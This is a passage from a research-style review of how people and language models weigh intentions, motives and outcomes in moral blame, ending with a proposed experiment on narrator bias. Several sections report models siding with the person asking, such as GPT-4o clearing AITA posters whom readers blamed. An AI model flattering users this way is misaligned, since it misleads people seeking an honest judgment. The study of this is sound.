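Another explanation is possible because participants gave their moral verdict before rating negligence. Some may have called the mother negligent to justify a harsh verdict. Experiments that vary negligence directly help with this problem. Nobes and Panagiotaki used a story in which someone confronts a suspected intruder, who turns out to be a burglar or a family friend. They changed the weapon to make the person confronting the intruder more or less negligent. The weapon had only a slight effect on moral judgments, while participants' own ratings of negligence had a substantial one. We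 would expect this if people's sense of negligence partly follows their verdict, though changing the weapon may simply have changed negligence too little.

Nobes and Panagiotaki used a stronger contrast, in which the person was armed or unarmed and the suspected intruder was hurt or unhurt, and found that outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment. In *They should have known better*, most participants assigned severe punishment to a driver only when the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. Negligence therefore explains much of the effect of outcome on blame, but people also seem to punish for the harm itself.

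### Foreseen harms and foreseen benefits

In the experiments so far, the story establishes what the person believes or wants. When people have to decide for themselves whether someone acted intentionally, their answer can depend on whether the result was good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants only profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment.

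Of those who read this version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern when 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he took them out intentionally.

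Philosophers and psychologists call this the side-effect effect. Across both stories, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. People who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the side effect intentional (correlation 0.53). Knobe suggests that people's moral judgment may shape whether they see a side effect as intentional, whereas the usual assumption is that they first work out the intention and then assign blame.

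In a reply, Knobe recounts that the philosophers Adams and Steadman accepted this as a finding about ordinary language but worried about how people use the word "intentionally". A participant who calls the harm intentional might mainly mean that the chairman deserves blame for it. On either interpretation, asking people whether an act was intentional doesn't measure intention independently of moral judgment.

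A researcher who asked whether Paul hurt Marta intentionally, then used the answers to explain how much people blamed him, could therefore be measuring blame twice. Establishing his intention in the story would be safer. The story should also separate what Paul wanted from what he expected, as Cushman's stories do. Paul may have wanted only to help with the rent but known that Marta would be furious. If the story says only that he "meant well", some readers will assume that he didn't foresee her reaction and others that he did.

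### When the wrongdoer only claims a good intention

The standard stories present a character's intentions as fact, so they show how far people excuse someone whose innocence is certain. In an example from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, Matilda sees a child about to dive into the shallow end of a pool and says nothing. Readers learn from the narration that a label on the side made her believe it was the deep end. The child breaks his neck. If readers had only Matilda's word for the label, they would also have to decide whether to believe her.

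Knobe's chairman describes his own attitude, but he has little reason to lie, because he admits his indifference before the programme starts and the admission makes him look worse. Paul explains his motive after the damage, in a way that makes him look better. We therefore can't infer much about how readily people would believe Paul from how readily they believe the chairman.

When nobody states a motive, observers have to infer one. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) examine how people do this when an act has several noticeable effects, such as raising a hand and hitting someone who has suddenly stood up. They note that moral judgments can change dramatically depending on which effect people think the person intended.

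Some of the research described earlier gives indirect evidence on whether people believe wrongdoers' claimed motives. In the study by Lees and colleagues, observers misjudged the wrongdoers, which suggests that they don't simply adopt a wrongdoer's view of the act. On AITA, unintended harms drew only slightly fewer blaming votes than intentional ones. The difference could be small because voters doubted the posters' motives, or because the two groups had done different things.

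A rough calculation shows how much such doubts could matter. Suppose an observer would give an act 3.48 if it was certainly an accident and 1.29 if it was certainly intended, the averages that Gan and colleagues found. If the observer thinks there is a 54% chance that the wrongdoer's claim of innocence is true, and weights the two ratings by their probabilities, the result is:

0.54 × 3.48 + 0.46 × 1.29 = 2.47

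The doubt lowers the rating by a full point, even though the observer gives a proven innocent intention as much weight as before. The 54% comes from the earlier invented example about Paul, so the calculation illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how trusting people are. If a model read the same claim and rated the act 3.48, its rating would reflect more trust in the claim than this observer has, but not necessarily more weight on good intentions.

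### Making a fair comparison with models

Researchers have given language models the same kinds of stories. The human results show that, for a fair comparison, people and models should answer the same question about the same text, and the text should establish the intention as fact.

Models and people should also see the same number of versions. A model that reads each story in a new conversation should be compared with people who read only about Anna or only about Beth, and a model that reads both stories in one prompt should be compared with people who judged the two mothers together. A researcher who compared a model's separate verdicts with people's side-by-side verdicts could find that the model was more influenced by outcome simply because it couldn't compare the two stories.

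The order of the facts has to match too. Gan and colleagues' stories gave the intention first and the outcome last. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports that later information has more influence (a recency effect), so putting the outcome last could make people give it more weight. Models may have a similar tendency, since in Tennant and colleagues' experiments the later of two reasons had more influence when the user gave them in separate messages.

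The average human rating is also an incomplete standard because people disagree. *Innocent intentions* (Young and Saxe, 2009) linked differences in how much adults forgave accidental harm to differences in their brain activity. A model's verdicts on accidents could be more forgiving than the average person's and still fall well within the human range. Judgments also change with age. According to Tsoi (2018), young children judge mainly by outcomes and only later begin to judge accidents less harshly.

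Results from these stories may not carry over to quarrels. Young and Saxe (2011) found that people give intention more weight when judging harm than when judging violations of purity, such as breaking a taboo about food or sex. The 64 stories in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* all describe physical injuries in the third person. They leave the relationship between the two people undefined, and the person who acts never benefits from the harm. Paul's case involves a confidence, a family and a narrator with something to gain from a favorable verdict. A model could closely match people's judgments of the coffee story and still differ from them when Paul asks whether he was wrong.

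## How language models weigh intention against outcome

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first version of ELEPHANT with the example of park visitors who found no bins, left their bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked AITA whether they had been wrong. A reader blamed them, explaining that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared them and called their "intention to clean up" commendable.

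GPT-4o may have let a good intention excuse a bad result, but there are other possible explanations for its verdict. It also faulted the park for having no bins, while the reader thought the park had deliberately not provided any, so they may have disagreed about the park rather than about how much intentions matter. The post, as Cheng and colleagues print it, describes a search for bins but doesn't mention an intention to clean up. GPT-4o inferred that intention and mentioned it only after giving its verdict, so it may have added it afterwards as a justification.

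On average, the eight models in the study cleared 42% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Any kind of leniency would raise that figure, so counting more cases of this kind wouldn't show how the models weigh intention against outcome.

To find out whether the intention mattered, a researcher would have to change only that part of the post, for example by having the visitors admit that they couldn't be bothered to carry the bags. Separately changing whether a warden collects the bags or foxes tear them open would show how much the outcome matters. GPT-4o gives intentions too much weight if the ratio of the intention's effect to the outcome's effect is larger for its verdicts than for readers' verdicts.

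The comparison has to be relative because models often exaggerate the differences people respond to. In the coffee stories, a harmful intention lowered people's ratings by 2.9 points and a harmful outcome by 1.7. A model that exaggerated both effects by a fifth would lower its ratings by 3.5 and 2.0 points, but would still give intention the same weight relative to outcome as people do.

### Outcome effects in older models

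Outcomes strongly affected the models' answers in an early set of comparisons. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, usually collecting 100 answers from each model. Newer models have long since replaced all four.

In an experiment reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants to read about someone taking a risk and estimate how likely an accident was. Participants then learned whether the accident had happened. They judged its objective probability, how far the person should have expected it, how reckless and negligent the person was, and how much blame and punishment the person deserved.

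Among people, the accident made every judgment except recklessness significantly harsher, by about 0.46 to 0.83 standard deviations. In GPT-4, Claude and Llama, it affected all six judgments, by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. Gemini's answers changed significantly only for the two judgments of probability, but it gave just 28 usable answers.

The models' effects look larger than they are because an effect size in standard deviations is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and the models' answers had a little over half the spread of people's (0.88 against 1.62). If people's answers had varied as little as the models' did, the largest human effect would have been about 1.5 instead of 0.83, with the same averages. The narrower spread could account for the smallest of the models' effects, but probably not for Claude's effect on blame, which was 4.47.

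Llama's results warrant more caution. Its probability estimates differed between the two groups by 0.60 standard deviations before it had received the outcome, when the text was the same for both groups. Almeida and colleagues had to discard nearly half of Llama's answers as invalid, and losing more answers from one group than the other may have created some of the differences between them.

In a second version, each model received both outcomes together. The table shows the effect of the accident on Claude 2.1's judgments, in standard deviations:

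| Judgment | One outcome at a time | Both outcomes together |
|---|---|---|
| Should have expected the accident | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When Claude could compare the lucky and unlucky person, it rated their conduct as more alike, but the difference in blame grew. When GPT-4 could compare them, it rated them as equally reckless and equally negligent, with any difference within chance, but still gave the unlucky one more blame and punishment. When human participants saw both outcomes, the differences that remained in their ratings were also mainly in blame and punishment.

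A judge who cared mostly about intentions would have blamed the two about equally. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that the models of 2023 gave intentions so much weight that outcomes hardly mattered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment never varied the intention, and the same models might also have exaggerated its effect.

Almeida and colleagues also used Knobe's story of the chairman who cares only about profit, in which his decision harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini said in every usable answer that he harmed it intentionally, and never said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe's participants leaned the same way but were far from unanimous. Neither the models' answers nor the participants' show how much an intention counts, because the chairman's attitude is the same in both versions. The models'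 uniformity does show why 100 answers from one model are closer to one person answering 100 times than to answers from 100 people.

An experiment on deception comes closer to varying the motive. In one version, a doctor wants to hide from a dying woman that her son has died, because comforting her would take time on a busy day. In another, the doctor wants to hide it so that she can die in peace. GPT-4 always called the first lie forbidden and the second permissible. Across the experiment's stories, between 10% and 40% of people departed from the expected answers. But the two versions also differ in other facts, since in the first the woman would want to know the truth and in the second she has less than an hour to live.

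In a third version, a sister lies because bad news would kill a woman recovering from a heart attack. GPT-4 labeled this lie morally required less often than people did, although it distinguished the kind lie from the selfish one more sharply than they did.

### Harm as a means or as a side effect

Some experiments vary intention indirectly, by changing whether a harm is a means to someone's goal, and so intended, or a side effect they only foresee. People generally judge someone more leniently when the harm is a side effect.

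In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and models found an act permissible when the harm was a means and when it was a side effect. They used 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each dilemma from people, and had experts record which kind of harm it involved. No model was clearly more likely to find the act permissible when the harm was a side effect.

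This is only weak evidence that the models gave intention too little weight, because the two groups contained different stories, and other differences between them could have hidden the effect. The models also matched people's answers poorly overall. GPT-4 did best, giving the same answer as people ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") for 42% of the stories. People had split nearly evenly on 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%.

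*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used matched versions of each story. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it. The versions differ in whether the loss is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acts or fails to stop a colleague. The researchers gave a selection of items from ten such scenarios to 100 people, and the same scenarios to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

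People rated the act 0.09 points less permissible (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16) when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. They also rated the harm 0.19 points more intended. Permissibility ratings fell more, by 0.24 points, when Noor could have avoided the harm. Both models' ratings moved in the same directions as people's, but the link between intention and permissibility was weaker in the models.

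GPT-4 showed the difference in one study but not in the other. Matched stories make a small effect easier to detect, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The wording may explain more. Noor's story contains the phrase "as a means to", which makes the harm's role explicit, and GPT-4 had written the material itself. Neither study included accidental harm or failed attempts to cause harm.

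Question format can also change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A small difference between two studies may therefore reflect the format of their questions rather than how models weigh intentions.

### Consequences in newer models

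Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including more recent ones, on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages. The researchers added a phrase that spelled out the good consequences, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the decision-maker's family.

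Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the consequences moved them most. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the consequences moved people least:

| Addition to the story | Rise in people's willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|
| The victims are family | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Good consequences spelled out | 8.3 points |

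The pattern varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family ties, and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally responded less to any of the additions.

The study is of limited use for understanding how models assign blame. Its questions were about which action to choose before the outcome was known, so the consequences were expected rather than actual. The added phrases can also describe a motive. "To prevent greater loss of life" gives both the purpose of a killing and its expected result, so a model could be responding to either.

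### Similar verdicts, kinder motives

A judge has to decide what someone's motive was before giving it any weight, and a model could differ from people at that step. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested for such a difference with a story in which Dr Schmitt charges an insurer for treatment that patients never received. The person to be judged is Dr Bauer, a colleague who finds out and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

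Five models rated Bauer's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales, as had two groups of people (125 and 742) in earlier research. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when Bauer reported the fraud than when he stayed silent, with the smaller human group for comparison:

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
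| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm others | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Both people and models judged Bauer more favorably when he reported the fraud than when he stayed silent. But people did not think he cared more about helping others when he reported it, and they suspected him more of wanting to hurt his colleague. Every model judged him more concerned for others when he reported the fraud, and no model's ratings of his hostility rose as much as people's did.

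The models agreed with people about character less closely than the correlations suggest. Their average ratings for Bauer's four choices correlated with people's at 0.90 or above in this group, but a correlation over four points can hide large differences. Llama's correlation was 0.92, although it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08). High correlations can also hide differences when there are more cases. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

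Wu and Dreher also compared how strongly motive ratings were linked to character ratings in people and in models. People who thought Bauer more hostile rated his character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and in some it almost disappeared. Those models may have given a bad motive less weight than people did, but the models rarely gave high hostility ratings, and a link is hard to detect when one of the ratings barely varies.

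A November follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), found the same charitable judgments in current models. Wu and Shi gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated him as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

To look for the cause, Wu and Shi examined Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose internal activity they could read. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect each motive in the model's activity. They then put the probe's readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposing one. These are the results when Bauer went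 to the authorities:

| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings roughly matched the probe's readings for the two selfish or hostile motives, but were well above them for the two good motives. There is therefore no sign that Gemma detected malice and then left it out of its rating. Wu and Shi conclude that the missing malice and the extra virtue have different causes. Adjusting the output might correct the extra virtue, but it would not restore malice that the model never inferred. However, the probe reads only one pattern in the activity of one fairly small model, and it could miss other signs of malice.

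Gemma's answers usually included a bad motive once the story supplied one. In a similar case at an insurance company, Wu and Shi had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". At most 1% of its answers mentioned harming or embarrassing his colleagues, while people had done so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

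This charity did not depend on first-person narration, since Bauer and Stephan are characters in someone else's account and neither is the model's user. A model could therefore judge Paul charitably for the same reason that it judges Bauer charitably.

Gemma might not assume the best of everyone, however. It rated a Bauer who stayed silent lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. One possible explanation is that when a model approves of an act, it attributes good motives to the person who did it, much as Knobe suggested that moral judgments shape what people see as intentional. If so, GPT-4o's praise for the park visitors' intention could be a result of clearing them rather than the reason for it.

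### Responsible patients and scarce treatment

The clearest sign that models give a state of mind extra weight comes from a study of knowledge, which can excuse or condemn someone much as intention can. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet may have contributed to the illness. The researchers ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations, and compared the answers with those from an earlier study of people.

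People rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random, with the explanation that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. Extended reasoning brought the models' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but if anything made the models more likely to choose at random.

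Depending on the version, the patient knew the risk, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no way of knowing. Models lowered their ratings of responsibility for uninformed patients more than people did. These ratings resemble the judgments of negligence that explain much of the outcome effect in people, since both depend on what someone should have known.

The finding supports a narrower claim than the one about intentions. Every patient in these stories becomes ill without meaning to, so neither the intention nor the outcome varies. The models may also have exaggerated the effect of knowledge, as older models exaggerated the effect of an accident. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models follow a principle of informed consent.

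A model that chooses at random may still blame the patient. Someone can think a drinker responsible for drinking and still object to withholding treatment as a penalty. Similarly, a chatbot could judge that Paul had wronged Marta and still advise her to answer his calls, so a researcher who inferred its verdict from that advice would wrongly conclude that it had judged him blameless.

The wording of the question also mattered here. Models were much less willing than people to say that the patient was "at fault" for not getting the kidney, although those with extended reasoning agreed closely with people about whether the patient was "responsible" for it. People showed no comparable difference between the two words. AITA users judge who is at fault, so models could look more lenient on AITA posts than in a study about responsibility.

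### Do models give intentions more weight than people do?

When the text establishes the intention as fact, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that models weigh it more. The knowledge study suggests that models give extra weight to what a person had in mind. The older models' strong reactions to accidents suggest the opposite, as does the weak link between hostile motives and character in the billing study. These experiments differ in their models, questions and stories, so combining their results would mean little.

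No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both current models and a human sample on all four combinations of good or bad intention with good or bad outcome. A model that judges an accident leniently may be giving more credit for innocent intentions, giving less weight to harm, or assigning less blame to everyone. Distinguishing these explanations requires a study that includes both accidents and failed attempts.

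There is better evidence that models attribute kinder motives than people do, at least to someone who reports wrongdoing. That alone could make their verdicts more lenient. A model and a reader might agree on how far a good motive excuses Paul but still judge him differently because the reader suspects he enjoyed telling their mother.

The claim is untested for stated intentions. None of the experiments described so far varies the narrator's claimed motive while keeping the conduct and outcome the same, and none crosses the narrator's identity with the intention. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences of self-defence to posts, which slightly increased blame, but those sentences claimed innocence without giving a motive. There is also no matching human result to compare a model with, because the standard stories present intentions as fact.

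The billing story suggests why adding a good motive would be a poor way to fill this gap. Stating that Bauer reported the fraud out of professional duty raised Gemma's rating of his sense of duty only from 1.05–1.26 to just over 1.4, because the rating was already high without that statement. Stating that he wanted to harm Schmitt raised the hostility rating far more, in most versions from around 0 to 0.5–1.

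If the same holds for quarrels, Paul saying he was worried about the rent might barely change a model's verdict, because the model would have treated his motive as kind anyway. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had discounted his claim. Admitting to an old grudge against his sister would change the verdict more, to Paul's disadvantage, but he is unlikely to volunteer it.

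## A test that separates narrator bias, leniency and credit for intentions

A model that clears Paul may favour him because he is the one asking, believe too readily that he meant well, or dislike blaming anyone. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary the narrator, the motive and the outcome within the same disputes. The earlier experiments each varied only part of this:

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Can it detect general leniency? | Human judges |
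|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The conflict, loosely | Narrator, wording, some facts | No | Reddit voters, original posts only |
| Mazur | The facts | Narrator, emotion | No, the model picks a side | None |
| Farzi and colleagues | Every comment | Which speaker is "Me" | No, the model must blame someone | Crowdworkers, on the attack only |
| Isley and colleagues | One party's facts | "I" or "Person A" | No | First-person posts only |
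| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Conflict and narrator | Voice, self-defence, prompt | Partly, the model can clear both | None |
| Samanta and colleagues | The facts | Reading or conversation | No | Reddit voters |
| *Synthetic Socratic Debates* | The post | The model's role | No, one scale covers both parties | Reddit voters |
| Almeida and colleagues | The conduct | Outcome | Yes, against people's average | Yes |
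| Wu and Dreher | The situation | What the person did | Yes, against people's average | Yes |

The experiments that had each party narrate did not ask people to judge both versions, and the two that compared models with people on the same stories did not vary which party narrated.

### Eighteen versions of one dispute

A combined test would start from a list of agreed facts, not from one party's post. In each dispute one person is the accused, whose conduct is in question. Here that is Paul, and every version includes Marta's request for secrecy. Three narrators, three kinds of motive and two outcomes give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions:

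| Factor | Version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Paul | "I told our mother that Marta had lost her job." |
| Narrator | Marta | "Paul told our mother that I had lost my job." |
| Narrator | Neither | "Paul told their mother that Marta had lost her job." |
| Paul's motive | Absent | The text gives no motive |
| Paul's motive | Stated | Paul says he was worried about the rent |
| Paul's motive | Established | A note above the story gives his worry as fact |
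| Outcome | Harmful | Their mother is distraught for days |
| Outcome | Harmless | Their mother takes the news calmly |

Establishing the motive requires a note outside the story, because anything Paul writes about his own motive is still only his word. The note could read, "Both parties agree that Paul was worried about the rent." When Marta tells the story, the stated motive becomes "He says he was worried about my rent", so she reports the claim without vouching for it. An irrelevant sentence of similar length should replace the motive or the note in versions that leave it out, so that the versions don't also differ in length.

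The two outcomes should differ only in luck, so every version should include the fact that Paul didn't know how his mother would react. Otherwise, he could be mistaken as well as unlucky in the harmful version, as Grace is in the coffee story.

The disputes should also leave the motive in doubt, so that Paul's claim can change the verdict. Asking a separate question in a new conversation can measure what the model already assumes: "How likely is it that Paul acted out of worry?" If Paul's claim raises that estimate but leaves the blame unchanged, the model accepts the claim but doesn't treat the motive as an excuse. If neither changes, the claim may match what the model already assumed, or the model may not accept it.

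### What the judges rate

For each text, the judge rates how much blame Paul and Marta each deserve, from 0 to 10, and says whether each was in the wrong. The judge can clear both or blame both. Blaming one never requires clearing the other, so the elimination effect in Farzi and colleagues' two-person conversations can't arise.

A verdict on only one person can miss how a model judges the other, as a study of gender shows. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 AITA conflicts so that each party was a man in some versions and a woman in others, then had four models judge the poster. Making the poster a woman reduced the poster's blame somewhat, but making the other party a woman increased it by much more. The verdicts on the poster couldn't show why, so the researchers also had the models rate the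 other party on a subset of posts. On a ten-point scale, the models rated women 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict than men who had done the same thing.

Swapping the narrator from Paul to Marta also changes the story from a man complaining about a woman to a woman complaining about a man. A model that reacts to that difference could appear to react to who is narrating. Men and women should therefore be the accused equally often across the disputes, and some disputes should be between people of the same sex.

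People should rate the same texts, and the researcher should randomly assign each person to a version. Wu and Dreher used human ratings from two groups. One group read about the fraud as something that had just happened in their own team, and the other read about it as something they had heard about later. The first group came from a university mailing list and a magazine's website and had an average age of 34. The second came from an online panel and had an average age of 49. Any difference between their ratings could be due to how the fraud was described or to who was rating it, so Wu and Dreher are right not to attribute it to the description.

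Each person should see only one version of a dispute, and a model should read each version in a new conversation, so that neither can compare outcomes.

### The regression

A regression estimates how much each factor adds to the blame while the others stay the same. For the blame that a judge gives the accused:

blame = *b*₀ + *b*₁ Self + *b*₂ Other + *b*₃ Stated + *b*₄ Established + *b*₅ Harm + *b*₆ (Self × Stated) + *u* + error

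Each named term is 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. Self means that the accused narrates, and Other means that the other party does. Both are 0 in a neutral version. The term *u* accounts for some disputes involving worse conduct than others. The analysis of human ratings needs a similar term for each rater, since some people are harsher than others.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How much blame does the accused get in a neutral, harmless version with no motive? | *b*₀ |
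| How much less blame does the accused get when narrating than when the other party narrates? | *b*₂ − *b*₁ |
| How much does an established good motive excuse? | −*b*₄ |
| How much blame does a bad outcome add? | *b*₅ |
| How much does a claimed motive excuse when somebody else reports it? | −*b*₃ |
| How much more does it excuse when the accused makes the claim as narrator? | −*b*₆ |

The second row is the narrator gap, measured in points of blame instead of acquittals, for versions in which the accused claims no motive. When he claims one, the gap is *b*₂ − *b*₁ − *b*₆. A generally lenient model assigns low blame to the accused whichever party narrates, and low blame to the other party too.

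The formula assumes that Paul's claim counts equally in the neutral version and in Marta's telling. Adding an Other × Stated interaction term would test that assumption, and adding Established × Harm would test whether a good motive excuses more when the result is bad.

Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression of the same kind, with a term for each party's gender, one for their interaction and one for each post. Their regression predicted the odds of a guilty verdict instead of a rating, and a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. With GPT-5 mini, making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 9.2. Yet the model changed only 10.7% of its verdicts when either party's gender changed, with a net shift of 4.8 percentage points. These figures can both be right because most posts were far from the borderline. If the chance of blame is 1%, multiplying the odds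 by 9.2 raises it only to 8.5%. A report on narrator bias should therefore give the shift in percentage points even if it also gives odds.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs the test and gets these invented average ratings of the accused when the outcome is harmful:

| Judge | Narrator | No motive | Stated motive | Established motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Accused | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
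| Model | Other party | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Model | Neither | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| People | Accused | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| People | Other party | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| People | Neither | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

When the outcome is harmless, the model's ratings are all 1.8 points lower and people's are all 1.5 points lower.

With no motive in the text, the model gives the accused 1.0 point less blame when he narrates than when the other party does. People show the same tendency, by 0.6 points. The comparison between them is a difference of differences:

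(5.0 − 4.0) − (5.8 − 5.2) = 0.4

The model's own gap of 1.0 is enough to show narrator bias, because the facts are the same in both tellings. The 0.4 is a separate measure of whether the model is more biased than people are. Compared with the neutral version, the model's verdict is 0.8 points more favorable to the accused when he tells the story and 0.2 points less favorable when the other party tells it.

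General leniency cancels out of these subtractions, but it shows in the averages. Across the two parties' tellings with no motive, the model's ratings average 4.5 and people's average 5.5. If the model also rates the other party about a point lower than people do, then it is generally more lenient than people and hasn't just shifted blame from one party to the other.

When the accused narrates, claiming a good motive lowers the model's rating by 1.2 points. When the other party reports the same claim, it lowers the rating by 0.5. For people the reduction is 0.4 either way. The difference of differences is therefore:

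(1.2 − 0.5) − (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.7

The model gives extra credit to a claim because the person making it is the narrator.

Relative to outcome, the model gives intention the same weight that people do. An established good motive lowers the model's rating by 1.8 points, and a bad outcome raises it by 1.8. For people, both effects are 1.5 points. The model's larger response to motive is therefore not evidence that it gives extra weight to good intentions, since its response to outcome is larger by the same amount.

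This imaginary model is lenient, favours narrators somewhat more than people do, and too readily accepts narrators' claims about their own motives. It doesn't give proven good intentions too much weight, so developers who trained it to give intentions less weight would be correcting a fault it doesn't have.

### How many disputes

The sample size is easiest to work out from the verdicts. A pair consists of two verdicts on the same person in the same dispute, one from each party's telling. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, excludes pairs with matching verdicts because they contain no evidence of a shift, and checks whether more of the remaining pairs differ in one direction than the other. Pairs in which the model rejects the person only in their own telling thus serve as a control for random changes.

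Suppose that 15% of pairs differ, with 10% favouring the person when narrating and 5% doing the opposite. The net shift is then 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs:

pairs = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √(0.15 − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

= (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025

≈ 468

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. About 470 disputes would be enough, counting one pair from each. The 18 versions supply more than one pair per dispute, but pairs from the same dispute resemble one another, so counting them as separate disputes would be a mistake.

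The gender study offers real figures to check the assumptions against. Applying the same formula to the published counts gives these requirements for detecting effects as large as those that Sharma and colleagues found:

| Model | Verdicts changed | Net shift | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1,660 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 2.4 points | 700 |
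| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 5.2 points | 540 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.8 points | 360 |

The assumptions are therefore reasonable, but a test with 470 disputes could easily miss a shift of 2 points. The DeepSeek model almost never blamed the poster, which left little room for change.

The extra credit for a narrator's own claim is harder to detect because it is a difference between two shifts. If the two shifts vary independently, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power requires about 940 disputes, and 470 disputes are enough only for a difference of about 7 points. The 0-to-10 ratings should help, since they can show a change too small to reverse a verdict.

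Collecting the human ratings is the most expensive part. At 18 versions each, 470 disputes make 8,460 texts. Five raters for every text would mean 42,300 readings, or 2,115 people reading 20 texts each. A cheaper plan would use six versions of each dispute, rotating them so that every version appears equally often. That would take 14,100 readings and 705 people, but the results would be somewhat less precise.

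### When wording passes for a moral shift

The form of the question can produce a false result even when the stories are perfectly matched. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, collecting 1.35 million answers. One prompt asked whether the model approved of an action, and another asked whether it opposed the action. A model with a consistent verdict should answer yes to one and no to the other.

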